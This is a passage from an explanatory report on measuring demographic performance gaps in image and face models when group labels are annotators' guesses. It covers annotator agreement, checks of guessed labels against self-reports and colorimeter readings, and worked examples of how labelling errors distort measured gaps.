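*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.786 for race between two team members who labelled 300 generated portraits. Agreement was lower for Hispanic faces, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.463, though this figure seems to include the classifying software as a third rater. Of the disagreements about these faces, 59% were between Hispanic and White and 33% were between Hispanic and Asian. An evaluator could reasonably use these labels to compare Black and White faces, but a gap involving Hispanic faces would be much less trustworthy.

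*EquiSteer* (2026), which presents a method for reducing bias in image generators, also found lower agreement on race than on its other attributes when two annotators labelled 600 generated images. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, 19 raters each gave their first impressions of 300 generated faces, 50 for each of six races named in the prompts. They often mixed up Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces. They labelled Middle Eastern faces as Indian more often than as Middle Eastern, and were almost as likely to label Latino faces as Middle Eastern as they were to label them as Latino.

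High agreement is easier to reach when the categories people confuse are left out. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), Raza, Powers and colleagues report a kappa of 0.74 for race on about 500 generated pictures of people in five occupations. They merged the race categories into Asian, Black and White, and excluded the few Latino and Middle Eastern people from their results. In *SynPAIN* (2025), a set of synthetic faces for research on expressions of pain, two annotators reached 0.92 for race and agreed completely on gender and age. Faces generated to a specification can be unusually easy to label, so scores like these are a poor guide to agreement on ordinary photographs.

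The best evidence on ordinary photographs comes from an older paper, *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023). Three crowd workers labelled each person in pictures from the web, seeing only the part of the picture that contained the person. All three agreed on gender for 92.5% of people, but on ethnicity for only 50.9% and on age band for 48.8%.

| Study | Images | Gender | Age | Race or ethnicity |
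|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mucher and colleagues, November 2026 | generated portraits | – | – | 0.79 |
| Flathers and colleagues, March 2026 | generated videos | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Raza and colleagues, September 2025 | generated pictures | 0.82 | – | 0.74 |
| *SynPAIN*, July 2025 | synthetic faces | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Garcia and colleagues, April 2023 | web photographs | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

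All the values are kappas, but the rows aren't strictly comparable. Garcia and colleagues offered eight ethnic categories, including "other", while Raza and colleagues used three. Age bands also differ, and plain kappa gives a disagreement between "young adult" and "adult" the same weight as one between "baby" and "senior". Garcia and colleagues' adult band starts at 30, so two workers who guess that someone is 29 and 31 would disagree.

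Majority voting can hide this disagreement. At least two of the three workers chose the same age band for 97.2% of people, so nearly everyone received a majority label. Someone who downloads only those labels won't see that the workers were unanimous less than half the time. Garcia and colleagues also released the individual answers.

Garcia and colleagues' skin-tone labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.24 on the six Fitzpatrick types, far below the alpha of 0.935 in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, by Matias and colleagues. But much of the apparent difference between the two datasets comes from the choice of statistic, since Matias and colleagues' annotators reached a plain kappa of only about 0.32. When Garcia and colleagues merged the six types into lighter and darker, their kappa rose to 0.59.

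### What agreement proves

High agreement shows that annotators share a standard, but that standard may be wrong. Garcia and colleagues suspect that their workers' similar backgrounds increased agreement about ethnicity. Of the 84 workers, 73.8% came from the United States.

The *SynPAIN* figures suggest that annotators can share mistakes as well. The two annotators matched the dataset's own race labels for 93.0% and 90.5% of faces. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed with each other on about 84% of faces. But their kappa was 0.92, and kappa can't exceed raw agreement, so they agreed on at least 92%. They must therefore have both departed from the dataset's labels on the same faces at least 4% of the time, compared with less than 1% for independent mistakes. Perhaps the generator drew some faces that didn't look like the intended race, in which case the annotators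 were right about how those faces look and the dataset's labels were wrong.

Low agreement is more informative about accuracy than high agreement, at least if each person has one correct label. When two annotators disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Two annotators who match on 38.8% of people disagree on 61.2%, so their average error rate is at least half that, 30.6%, and their average accuracy is at most 69.4%. No similar calculation sets a minimum, because two annotators who agree on every face could both be wrong about all of them.

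Agreement comes much closer to proving that a label is right when the label is meant to record how people perceive someone. If nearly everyone in the relevant population perceives a face as a woman's, then "perceived as a woman" is correct, whatever the person's gender. For self-reported identity or measured skin colour, even complete agreement can't replace comparing the label with the person's own report or an instrument reading.

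## Checking guesses against self-reports and instruments

To find out how often annotators are wrong, an evaluator needs reference labels for at least some people in the test data. A reference label is the self-report or instrument reading treated as correct. The people with both a guess and a reference label form a checked subset, which is usually small because the evaluator has to contact someone to get each reference label.

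### Drawing the sample and building the error matrix

A random sample of the whole test set contains few of the faces that matter most. It is better to split the set by guessed label and by whether the model failed, then sample at random within each part, taking a larger share of the rare labels and the failures. Failures need a larger share because the effect of labelling errors on the gap depends on whether annotators mislabel those faces more often than the rest.

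In the face-detector example, suppose annotators put 900 of the 2,000 faces in group A and 1,100 in group B. The evaluator asks people which group they belong to, sampling half of those whose faces the detector missed and a tenth of the others.

| Guessed label | Detector | Faces | People asked | Say they are in A | Say they are in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | missed | 170 | 85 | 80 | 5 |
| A | found | 730 | 73 | 64 | 9 |
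| B | missed | 130 | 65 | 20 | 45 |
| B | found | 970 | 97 | 16 | 81 |

This sample of 320 people includes 150 whom the detector missed. A simple random sample of the same size would include about 48.

The raw counts no longer represent the test set, so the evaluator has to weight them. Each missed face in the sample counts as two faces and each found face as ten. Adding up the weighted counts gives the error matrix, a table of how often each reference group receives each guessed label.

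| | Self-reported A | Self-reported B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed A | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Guessed B | 200 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Each column shows the share of a group that annotators labelled correctly, called sensitivity. It is 80% for group A (800 of 1,000) and 90% for group B. Each row shows the share of a label's uses that are correct, called positive predictive value. It is 89% for label A (800 of 900) and 82% for label B. Annotators miss more of group A than of group B, but label A is correct more often than label B. Without the weights, the positive predictive values would be 91% for label A and 78% for label B.

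The share of a group's labels that are correct also depends on how common the group is. If the same annotators, with the same error rates, labelled 100 people from group A and 1,900 from group B, they would correctly label 80 people as A and wrongly add 190 from B. Only about 30% of the A labels would be correct.

Estimates from a checked subset this small depend a good deal on chance. Of the 97 people in the last row of the sample, 16 belong to group A. Another random draw could easily have included 12 or 20, and the estimated share of group A labelled correctly would then have been 83% or 77%. Refusals are also a problem, because a random sample stays random only if nearly everyone answers.

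### Guessed race against self-reported race

Until 2003, clerks or clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, recorded a patient's race from observation. After that, they were supposed to ask. This change created a checked subset. In *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, Sohn, Zhang and colleagues (2006) compared the old and new entries for 966,152 patients.

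| Self-reported group | Patients | Share of group labelled correctly | Share of label that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 730,331 | 98% | 97% |
| Black | 177,541 | 94% | 94% |
| Hispanic White | 39,330 | 83% | 76% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 13,025 | 35% | 87% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 3,459 | 32% | 48% |
| Hispanic Black | 2,466 | 27% | 20% |

The old and new entries matched for 95% of patients, which Sohn and colleagues call excellent agreement. But 94% of the patients were White or Black, so the overall figure hides poor results for everyone else, as they acknowledge. Staff rarely recorded anyone as Asian or Pacific Islander. They were usually right when they did, but they recorded 47% of Asian or Pacific Islander patients as White.

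Those 6,160 people made up less than 1% of the patients whom staff had recorded as White, so such errors are hard to find with a small sample. If a researcher checked 500 patients with the White label, about four would be Asian or Pacific Islander, each representing some 1,470 others. Finding two instead of four would raise the estimated share of Asian or Pacific Islander patients labelled correctly from 36% to 47%, even if the researcher knew every other number exactly. Checking more patients with the rare label doesn't help, because the missing people are labelled White. An evaluator with several annotators per image can instead check more of the images on which the annotators disagreed.

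Only 39% of the patients treated in 2004 had a usable self-report (27% of women and 40% of men). Sohn and colleagues also left about 22,000 people out of the comparison, mostly because they reported several races or a Hispanic background that did not fit the old categories. Staff probably found many of these people hard to classify, so leaving them out makes the guesses look more accurate.

People who belong to more than one racial or ethnic group complicate any error matrix. *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* (2025) reports that 26.8% of the 561 patients surveyed at a children's hospital in Kansas City belonged to two or more groups, but the hospital's records showed this for only 11.6%. An evaluator can give people in multiple groups their own column, or count a guess as correct if it matches any group they named, which produces higher accuracy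 from the same guesses.

Newer comparisons show the same contrast between large and small groups, though their records mix observation with other sources. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* (2025) checked records against a questionnaire. Among serving and retired personnel, the records were correct for 93% of White people but only 9% of those who chose "other" on the questionnaire. Of the "other" labels in the records, 3% were correct.

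Error rates from one place may not hold in another. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* (2023) compared Florida hospital records with birth certificates. The typical hospital had the right label for 56% of Asian and Pacific Islander mothers, but a quarter of hospitals had it for 44% or less and another quarter for 69% or more. Hospital staff met their patients in person, so annotators working from photographs could well be less accurate than the figures in the table suggest. Evaluators should therefore draw the checked subset from their own test data when they can. Having annotators label a public dataset with self-reports, such as FHIBE, is cheaper, but its clearer pictures may make the annotators look more accurate than they are on the evaluators' own data.

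### Guessed age and gender

People tend to overestimate the ages of young adults and underestimate those of old adults. In *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs*, Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues (2026) put the average error at about four years too old for young adults and five years too young for old ones, based on studies by their laboratory and others. In *Your ID, please?* (2022), 68 observers guessed the ages of women aged 18 to 21, some wearing make-up or face masks. On average, 78% of the observers guessed more than a year too high, and one guessed about 15 years too high.

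Ganel and colleagues separate this bias from scatter, which is how far individual guesses fall from the average guess for the same face. The usual measure, the average distance from the real age, combines the two. *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated* (Ganel, Sofer and Goodale, 2022) reanalysed data in which, by this measure, 30 students were wrong by about 4.5 years for young women with neutral expressions and 7.3 years for women over 60. After removing the bias, the 2026 paper found that scatter rises until about age 60 and then falls.

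The distinction matters for age bands because averaging more guesses reduces only the scatter. Suppose a man of 68 looks 63 to the average annotator, single guesses have a standard deviation of seven years, and the oldest band starts after 65. One annotator has a 39% chance of putting him in the right band, but the average of ten guesses has only an 18% chance. If old people generally look younger than they are, the oldest band will miss many people who belong in it, though most of the people placed in it will be old enough.

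Even the "real" ages in such studies can be guesses. Ganel and colleagues tested a second set of 142 photographs, 28 of them from UTKFace, where software estimated the ages and a human checked them.

For gender, the error matrix needs a column for every self-reported category, including any that annotators could not choose. Suppose ten people in a sample of 1,000 are non-binary, and annotators who can choose only "man" or "woman" label 97% of the men and women correctly. Overall accuracy is 96%, even though every non-binary person is mislabelled.

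### Self-rated skin tone against a colorimeter

*Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, preprint 2024, journal version 2025) compares skin-tone ratings most directly with an instrument. The researchers measured volunteers' hands and faces with a colorimeter at two test sites. In the first of two experiments, 1,747 volunteers rated their own skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, the Monk scale and a new ten-swatch scale, the Colorimetric Skin Tone (CST) scale.

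Cook and colleagues built the CST scale from 2,517 colorimeter readings of faces that their laboratory had collected in earlier studies. They chose ten evenly spaced lightness (L*) values between 20 and 70, one for each swatch and about 5.6 units apart, then used regression to estimate the typical hue and colour intensity of skin at each value.

| Self-ratings by 1,747 people | Fitzpatrick | Monk | CST |
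|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in measured lightness that goes with one step | 14.7 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Variation in ratings that the regression explains | 30% | 57% | 61% |
| How much lighter White people rated themselves than Black people with the same measured colour, in steps | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The same difference, in units of lightness | 4.7 | 8.6 | 6.0 |

Both sets of swatches followed measured skin colour much more closely than the Fitzpatrick questions did. The CST scale did slightly better than Monk, and its chosen swatch was usually closer in colour to the person's measured skin, especially for lighter skin. The closer colour match is partly to be expected, because Cook and colleagues designed the CST swatches from their own laboratory's readings and then scored both scales against more readings from the same laboratory.

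The screen's background colour also affected the ratings. People chose swatches 0.7 of a step lighter on the Monk scale, and 1.1 steps lighter on the CST scale, when the background was white rather than grey. Cook and colleagues recommend neutral grey.

### Perceived race and the two-step difference

In the second experiment, 1,523 raters judged photographs of eight other people, four who identified as Black and four as White. Each subject had three photographs, taken with different cameras. Every rater saw one photograph of each subject, on a grey background, with either the Monk or the CST scale.

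In a regression that controlled for measured lightness, hue, colour intensity and gender, raters placed the White subjects 2.1 steps lighter on the Monk scale than the Black subjects, equivalent to 17.6 units of lightness. On the CST scale, the difference was 2.2 steps, or 13.3 units. The regression can't show whether raters made the White subjects too light, the Black subjects too dark, or both.

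Poor photographs are an unlikely explanation. The lightness of the photographed faces did not split by race in the same way, and raters largely corrected for exposure. Two of the cameras produced faces that differed by about 23 units of lightness, but the ratings shifted by the equivalent of only five or six.

Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all showed the racial difference, although Black raters gave slightly lighter ratings overall. About 250 people rated each photograph on each scale, so recruiting more raters, or a more varied group, would not have removed the difference. Agreement was also high, with an intraclass correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 on the Monk scale, so measuring agreement did not reveal the bias.

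The weak point is that there were only eight subjects. Cook and colleagues chose the lightest and darkest people available within each combination of race and gender, so most of the Black and White subjects did not overlap in lightness. The direct comparison depends on two pairs, each with a Black and a White subject of similar measured lightness. If one of those four people had an unusual hairstyle or expression that affected the ratings, the regression could attribute the effect to race. The regression uses five characteristics of the subjects to explain the ratings of eight people. The published 95% interval for the Monk difference, 1.8 to 2.3 steps, mostly reflects the thousands of ratings and is far too narrow as an estimate for Black and White people in general.

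The self-ratings are better evidence that some difference exists, because they come from 1,747 people, each with their own measurements. They point in the same direction, but the difference is just over one Monk step. People may judge themselves differently from strangers, so the self-ratings don't establish the size of the bias in photographs, but they make it likely that skin-tone labels carry some information about perceived race. If annotators give a Black person shade 7 and a White person with the same skin shade 5, a gap between "dark" and "light" faces is partly a gap between races.

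Levin and Banaji had found a similar effect with grey-scale faces in *Distortions in the perceived lightness of faces* (2006). They gave a face with typically Black features and one with typically White features the same average brightness. American observers who adjusted one face until it matched another treated the Black face as darker. Lyngs, Cohen and colleagues found the same distortion in Natal, Brazil, in *Hearing in color*.

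Laeng, Kiambarua and colleagues (2018), in *The "face race lightness illusion"*, asked people online which of the two faces was darker. Among African respondents, 86% chose the African face, as did 78% of Europeans and 73% of Asians, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Firestone and Scholl blurred the faces until most observers could no longer tell that their races differed, but observers still tended to call the blurred Black face darker. They concluded that other differences between the images, such as the pattern of light and shadow, could explain the result. *Contextual Effects in Face Lightness Perception Are Not Expertise-Dependent* replies that blurring preserves broad differences in contrast, which come from the shape of the face and could affect how light it looks. Laeng and colleagues suggest eye movements as another possible cause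 because the effect disappeared when they showed the faces for only 0.14 seconds.

Whether the bias comes from expectations about race or from the shapes of faces, annotators will give systematically different labels to people whose skin an instrument would rate the same. Evaluators therefore don't need to resolve this dispute to take the bias seriously. The cause matters more for prevention, because telling annotators to ignore race can't correct an illusion that comes from light and shadow.

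### When the reference label is wrong

Self-reports can change with the situation. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) presents a face-recognition benchmark of 5,103 Brazilian politicians, with race labels that the politicians declared when they registered as candidates. The categories include *parda*, which Brazilians base on appearance and social perception rather than descent, and which has no direct equivalent in American data. Diano and colleagues warn that electoral quotas and public funding may influence what candidates declare. If an annotator labels a politician white and the official record lists *parda*, the error may not be the annotator's.

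Wrong reference labels usually make annotators look less accurate than they are. Suppose two groups are the same size, annotators are right 80% of the time in each, and 5% of self-reports are wrong for reasons unrelated to the annotators' errors. The error matrix will show annotators as right only 77% of the time. If annotators and self-reports tend to be wrong about the same people, the matrix can make annotators look more accurate than they are.

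Instruments can also disagree with each other. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices, the Delfin SkinColorCatch and the Nix Spectro 2. Each device gave nearly the same result on repeated readings, with intraclass correlations of 0.99 and 0.97. But the individual typology angle (ITA) was lower on the Nix for every participant, by an average of 35.7°. One person who reported the fairest Fitzpatrick type had an ITA of −32° on the Nix, which counts as dark skin.

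The two devices' lightness readings correlated at 0.98, but a constant shift between devices doesn't affect correlation, and the ITA formula can turn a moderate shift in lightness into a large change in angle. With a yellowness of 15, a drop in lightness from 60 to 50 lowers ITA from 33.7° to 0°, while a drop from 30 to 20 lowers it by only about 10°. This may partly explain why the devices differed more for people with lighter skin.

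Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues had only one unit of each device and no agreed standard to test them against. The reading of −32° for someone with very fair skin suggests that the Nix's readings were too dark. They also cite an earlier study in which a Nix gave darker readings than an industry-standard instrument, but neither observation shows that the Delfin's readings were right.

An evaluator combining readings from two devices can measure some people with both and estimate a conversion. In this study, the best-fitting line was Nix ITA = 0.71 × Delfin ITA − 31.3°. A Delfin reading of 40°, in the intermediate band, corresponds to about −3° on the Nix, in the brown band, a difference of 43 degrees. At a Delfin reading of −50°, the difference is only 17 degrees. Adding the average difference of 35.7 degrees to every Nix reading would therefore make people with the darkest skin appear much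 too light on the Delfin's scale.

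## How wrong labels change the measured gap

In the face-detector example, the detector missed 170 of the 900 faces that annotators labelled A (18.9%) and 130 of the 1,100 that they labelled B (11.8%). An evaluator with only the guessed labels would therefore measure a gap of 7.1 percentage points, instead of the 10 points between the self-reported groups.

The gap shrank because the annotators' mistakes were unrelated to the detector's. The annotators labelled 80% of group A faces and 90% of group B faces correctly, whether or not the detector had found them. This is unrelated (non-differential) error, which is equally common within each true group where the model succeeds and where it fails. Related (differential) error is more common in one of those cases than in the other, and it can widen a gap, hide it or create one where none exists.

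### Two groups and unrelated error

Let a and b be the true failure rates of groups A and B. Let p be the share of A labels that are correct and q the share of B labels that are correct. The people labelled A are then a mixture, with a share p from group A and a share 1 − p from group B. Because the error is unrelated, members of B with the wrong label fail at the same rate, b, as the rest of their group. The same reasoning applies to members of A, so:

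failure rate under label A = p × a + (1 − p) × b

failure rate under label B = (1 − q) × a + q × b

Subtracting the rate under label B from the rate under label A gives:

measured gap = true gap × (p + q − 1)

If every label is correct, p and q are both 1 and the measured gap equals the true one. If annotators label at random, p is group A's share of the data and q is group B's. These add up to 1, so the measured gap is zero. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove the same result in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, although a line below their theorem mistakenly gives the true gap as the smaller one. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) treats p + q − 1 as a measure of how good guessed labels are.

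Now suppose the detector's test set is larger and less balanced, with 10,000 images of one person each, including 1,000 people with darker skin. The detector still misses 20% of darker-skinned people and 10% of the rest. Annotators label 90% of the darker-skinned people and 5% of the others as dark.

| | Darker-skinned | Lighter-skinned | Total | Missed by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled dark | 900 | 450 | 1,350 | 225 (16.7%) |
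| Labelled light | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 | 875 (10.1%) |

Of the 1,350 people labelled dark, 900 have darker skin, so p is 0.667. Of the 8,650 labelled light, 8,550 have lighter skin, so q is 0.988. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by p + q − 1, which is 0.655 here, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6.6 points. Nearly all of the loss comes from the dark label, because a third of the people given it have lighter skin. The 100 darker-skinned people labelled light have little effect on the result for a group of 8,650.

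Epidemiologists meet the same problem when they use imperfect exposure records to compare disease rates between people who were and were not exposed to a chemical. *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), stresses that unrelated error shrinks a difference only on average. In any one study, chance can push the result the other way. In the example above, random variation in which people the annotators mislabel would typically move the measured gap by about 0.6 points, so the gap would almost never reach 10. With 100 images instead of 10,000, and the same proportions, this variation would typically move the gap by about six points, and an overestimate would be quite likely.

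### Why the rarer group suffers most

The annotators in this example label 94.5% of people correctly, but the measured gap is still a third smaller than the true gap. This is because darker-skinned people are rare, which makes more of the dark labels wrong. The next table keeps the annotators' error rates and the true 10-point gap fixed and changes only the number of darker-skinned people.

| Darker-skinned people among 10,000 | Share of dark labels that are correct | p + q − 1 | Measured gap, in points |
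|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 95% | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 67% | 0.66 | 6.6 |
| 500 | 49% | 0.48 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 15% | 0.15 | 1.5 |

Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, write the result in terms of error rates and group sizes, which makes this effect explicit. With s and t as the shares of the two groups that annotators label correctly, g as the true share of darker-skinned people and m as the share of people labelled dark, their formula is equivalent to:

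p + q − 1 = (s + t − 1) × g(1 − g) / (m(1 − m))

In the example, s + t − 1 is 0.85. The rest of the formula multiplies this by 0.09/0.117, because annotators label 13.5% of people as dark when only 10% are.

The measured gap also depends on which people the annotators mislabel. Of their 550 mistakes, 450 are lighter-skinned people labelled dark. If all 550 were darker-skinned people labelled light, every dark label would be correct and the measured gap would be 9.4 points. If all 550 were lighter-skinned people labelled dark, it would be 6.5. Accuracy is 94.5% either way. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, for two groups of equal size, the measured gap is closest to the true one when all the mistakes fall on one group. But with 550 mistakes among 10,000 people in two equal groups, it is only about 0.1 points closer than when the mistakes are split evenly. The way mistakes are divided between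 the groups matters far more when one group is rare.

This suggests telling annotators to use the rare label only when they are sure. The group would then be smaller (450 people instead of 1,350), which makes its failure rate less certain. The people annotators are sure about may also be those with the darkest skin, on whom the detector fails most. In that case, labelling errors would no longer be unrelated to the detector's failures.

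A measured gap between groups can stay close to the true gap even when the labels miss many members of one group. In the hospital records that Sohn and colleagues checked, staff gave most Asian or Pacific Islander patients another label. But 87% of the patients labelled Asian or Pacific Islander did belong to that group, and the missed patients were a tiny share of those labelled White. If the labelling errors were unrelated to the outcome being measured, and the wrongly included 13% were all White, the measured gap between the two groups would be about 86% of the true gap.

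### A gap where none exists

Suppose next that the detector misses 10% of the people in each group, so there is no gap. In each group, 10% of the photographs are dim. The detector misses 40% of people in dim photographs and 6.7% of people in bright ones. Annotators mistake half of the lighter-skinned people in dim photographs for darker-skinned people, but none of those in bright photographs. As before, they label 90% of the darker-skinned people correctly, whatever the lighting.

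Of the 900 lighter-skinned people the detector misses, 360 are in dim photographs, and annotators label 180 of them dark, which is 20% of the misses. Of the 8,100 it finds, 540 are in dim photographs, and annotators label 270 of them dark, which is 3.3% of those found. Among the 1,350 people labelled dark, the detector therefore misses 270 (90 darker-skinned and 180 lighter-skinned), or 20%. Among the 8,650 labelled light, it misses 730, or 8.4%. The evaluator measures a gap of 11.6 percentage points, although the detector misses darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people at the same rate.

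As in the first case, the annotators label 900 darker-skinned and 450 lighter-skinned people as dark, so the error matrix is identical. An evaluator who knew only that matrix might assume that the labels had hidden part of the gap and adjust the measured gap of 11.6 upwards, when the true gap is zero. To see the problem, the evaluator has to build separate matrices for the images on which the model failed and those on which it succeeded.

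Splitting the images by lighting would also expose the false gap. The detector misses 40% of each labelled group in dim photographs and 6.7% of each in bright ones. The gap arises only because 40% of the people labelled dark are in dim photographs, compared with 5% of those labelled light. But the evaluator has to suspect lighting first, and blur, distance from the camera or a hat could have the same effect.

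A similar error can occur with medical records. *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology* considers a drug that has no effect on an illness that is twice as common in older people. If a database records 75% of the drug's use among older people but only 25% among younger people, those recorded as taking it will appear to have an 18% higher risk of the illness. Age has the same role here as dim lighting in the detector example.

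### Gaps that shrink, vanish or reverse

Labelling errors that are related to the detector's failures can also hide a real gap. Suppose the detector fails on overexposed photographs, which make everyone look lighter, and the true failure rates are again 20% for darker-skinned people and 10% for lighter-skinned people. Annotators label as light 30% of the darker-skinned people the detector misses, but only 5% of those it finds. They label as dark 1% of the lighter-skinned people it misses and 5.4% of those it finds. The measured failure rate is then about 11% for both labels, so the true 10-point gap does not show up.

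If annotators labelled half of the missed darker-skinned people as light and none of the missed lighter-skinned people as dark, the gap would reverse. The error matrix is the same in all four cases.

| Labelling errors | True gap | Failure rate, labelled dark | Failure rate, labelled light | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 10 | 16.7% | 10.1% | 6.6 |
| Related, through dim photographs | 0 | 20.0% | 8.4% | 11.6 |
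| Related, through overexposed photographs | 10 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.0 |
| Related, extreme version | 10 | 7.4% | 11.6% | −4.2 |

Whether wrong labels widen or narrow the measured gap depends on what makes the model fail. The gap tends to grow if the same conditions also make people look to annotators like members of the group with the higher failure rate, and to shrink if they make people look like members of the other group.

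*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) gives a limit that holds for any kind of labelling error and any number of groups. A labelled group's failure rate can't differ from the true group's by more than the total variation distance between the two groups. For two sets of images, this is the share of the larger set that isn't in the smaller one. In the example, it is 450/1,350 for the dark label and 450/9,000 for the light one, so the measured rates could be off by up to 33 and 5 points respectively. The limit is too wide to be much use for the rare group, but it shows that the measured rate for the common group is fairly close to the true one.

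### Related error in practice

Label errors can easily become related to the outcome when the person who supplies the label knows that outcome. Martin's *Example of Differential Misclassification Bias* describes a study in which women with and without melanoma reported how well they tanned. When the researchers asked shortly after the diagnosis, women who said they tanned little or not at all had 1.6 times the odds of melanoma. The same women's answers from years earlier, before any of them were ill, showed no link. Some of the patients had probably begun to understate how well they tanned. Annotators' labels may shift in a similar way if they can see a model's output, and so may people's reports of their own group if an evaluator first tells them that the model failed on them.

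Even when annotators don't know the outcome, their labelling errors can be related to the model's output if the label and the output rely on the same clues. Awasthi and colleagues used census records to train a program that predicts whether someone has a high income, then trained seven others to guess gender from the same records. Among people with high incomes, the share the first program identified correctly differed by 11.5 points between women and men. With the guessed genders, the measured gap ranged from 10.3 to 20.5 points, and six of the seven programs' guesses overstated it. Errors unrelated to the first program's output would have led to underestimates, apart from chance. The guessing programs were all between 82% and 85% accurate, and the least accurate one gave the closest estimate (12.0 points). Awasthi and colleagues also prove that even the most accurate possible guess can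 turn a gap of zero into one of 100 points.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) explains how the measured gap in loan approvals can be too large when lenders guess race from an applicant's neighbourhood. Members of a disadvantaged group who live in a richer area, where most residents belong to the advantaged group, are labelled as advantaged. They are also more likely than the rest of their group to get a loan, so leaving them out lowers the approval rate of the people still labelled disadvantaged.

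Cook and colleagues found that when annotators look at faces to label skin tone, their errors vary with perceived race. These errors may be correlated with a model's failures if the model does worse on facial features that tend to go with race.

### More than two groups

With several groups, the cases under each label are a mixture of all the true groups. If labelling errors are unrelated to model failures, the failure rate under a label is the average of the true groups' failure rates, weighted by each group's share of that label. These shares come from the rows of the error matrix.

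With three or more groups, the rule that unrelated error can only shrink a gap does not hold for every pair. Suppose a model fails on 10% of people with light skin, 10% with medium skin and 20% with dark skin. There are 1,000 people with medium skin and 1,000 with dark skin, and annotators label a fifth of each group as the other. The failure rate becomes 12% under the medium label and 18% under the dark one. The gap between dark and light shrinks from 10 points to 8, but a false 2-point gap appears between medium and light. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* states the general rule that if annotators confuse only two of three categories, the gap between those two shrinks, while the gap between either of them and the third can move in either direction.

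Wrong labels can even change how the groups rank. If three groups of 1,000 people have failure rates of 10%, 12% and 30%, and annotators mislabel 300 people from the 30% group as members of the 10% group, the measured failure rate for the 10% group rises to 14.6%. The group on which the model works best then appears to do worse than the group at 12%. This is unlikely with skin tones, since people rarely confuse the two ends of a scale, but racial categories have no such order. The raters in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, for example, often took Middle Eastern faces for Indian ones, so a high failure rate for Middle Eastern people could appear as a problem with Indian faces.

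Cooper, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, list having more than two categories among the main exceptions to the shrinking rule. Another exception is a study in which errors in the records of exposure and illness are correlated, as when both come from the same questionnaire. A benchmark has this problem if the same annotators judge both a person's group and whether the model's answer was right, because a careless annotator will get both wrong more often. Errors in the recorded outcome are a separate subject but can do as much damage. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, found that even a small racial bias in arrest records can cast doubt on conclusions about software that predicts reoffending.

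### Ordered scales and bins

An evaluator with Monk shades can fit a line to failure rate against shade. If annotators' errors are random and average zero, the fitted slope equals the true slope multiplied by the reliability of the ratings. For annotators like those Cu and colleagues used, that reliability would be about 0.37 with one rating per image and 0.64 with three. A constant shift, such as everyone choosing a shade too light, does not change the slope. If annotators compress the scale, so that two people five shades apart receive labels four shades apart, the fitted slope is 25% too steep. IARC warns that this kind of systematic bias can make an association look too weak or too strong.

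When evaluators cut the scale into bins, labelling error that was unrelated to model failure can become related to it. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* explains that this happens because people near a boundary are the most likely to be put in the wrong bin. These people also tend to have failure rates between those of the two groups.

In the earlier example, Monk shades 8 to 10 form the dark group, and the detector misses 20% of the group but only 14% of the people at shade 8. Suppose that the 100 darker-skinned people whom annotators label light are all at shade 8, and that the 450 lighter-skinned people whom they label dark are all at shade 7, where the detector misses 12%. The labelled groups then have failure rates of 17.8% and 9.9%. The gap is 7.8 points, compared with 6.6 if the same number of errors had fallen at random within each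 group. Errors at the boundary shrink the gap less here because the detector performs similarly on the people mislabelled in each direction. But the formula for unrelated error no longer applies, and an evaluator who uses it to estimate the true gap from 7.8 will get about 12 points instead of 10.

In *A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error*, Heavner and Burstyn (2015) simulated a million children, each with some level of exposure to a chemical that raised the risk of autism-related traits. They added random error to the exposure levels, then split the children into exposed and unexposed groups at 61 different cut-offs. Although the error was unrelated to the outcome, the resulting labels were more accurate for exposed children with the traits than for exposed children without them. The measured association still weakened as the error grew.

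The odds ratio also depended on the cut-off. When the true effect was moderate, a cut-off near the middle of the range tended to give an odds ratio below 2, which a reader might dismiss, while a cut-off near either end gave one above 2. Heavner and Burstyn recommend plotting the result for a wide range of cut-offs.

### Intersecting groups

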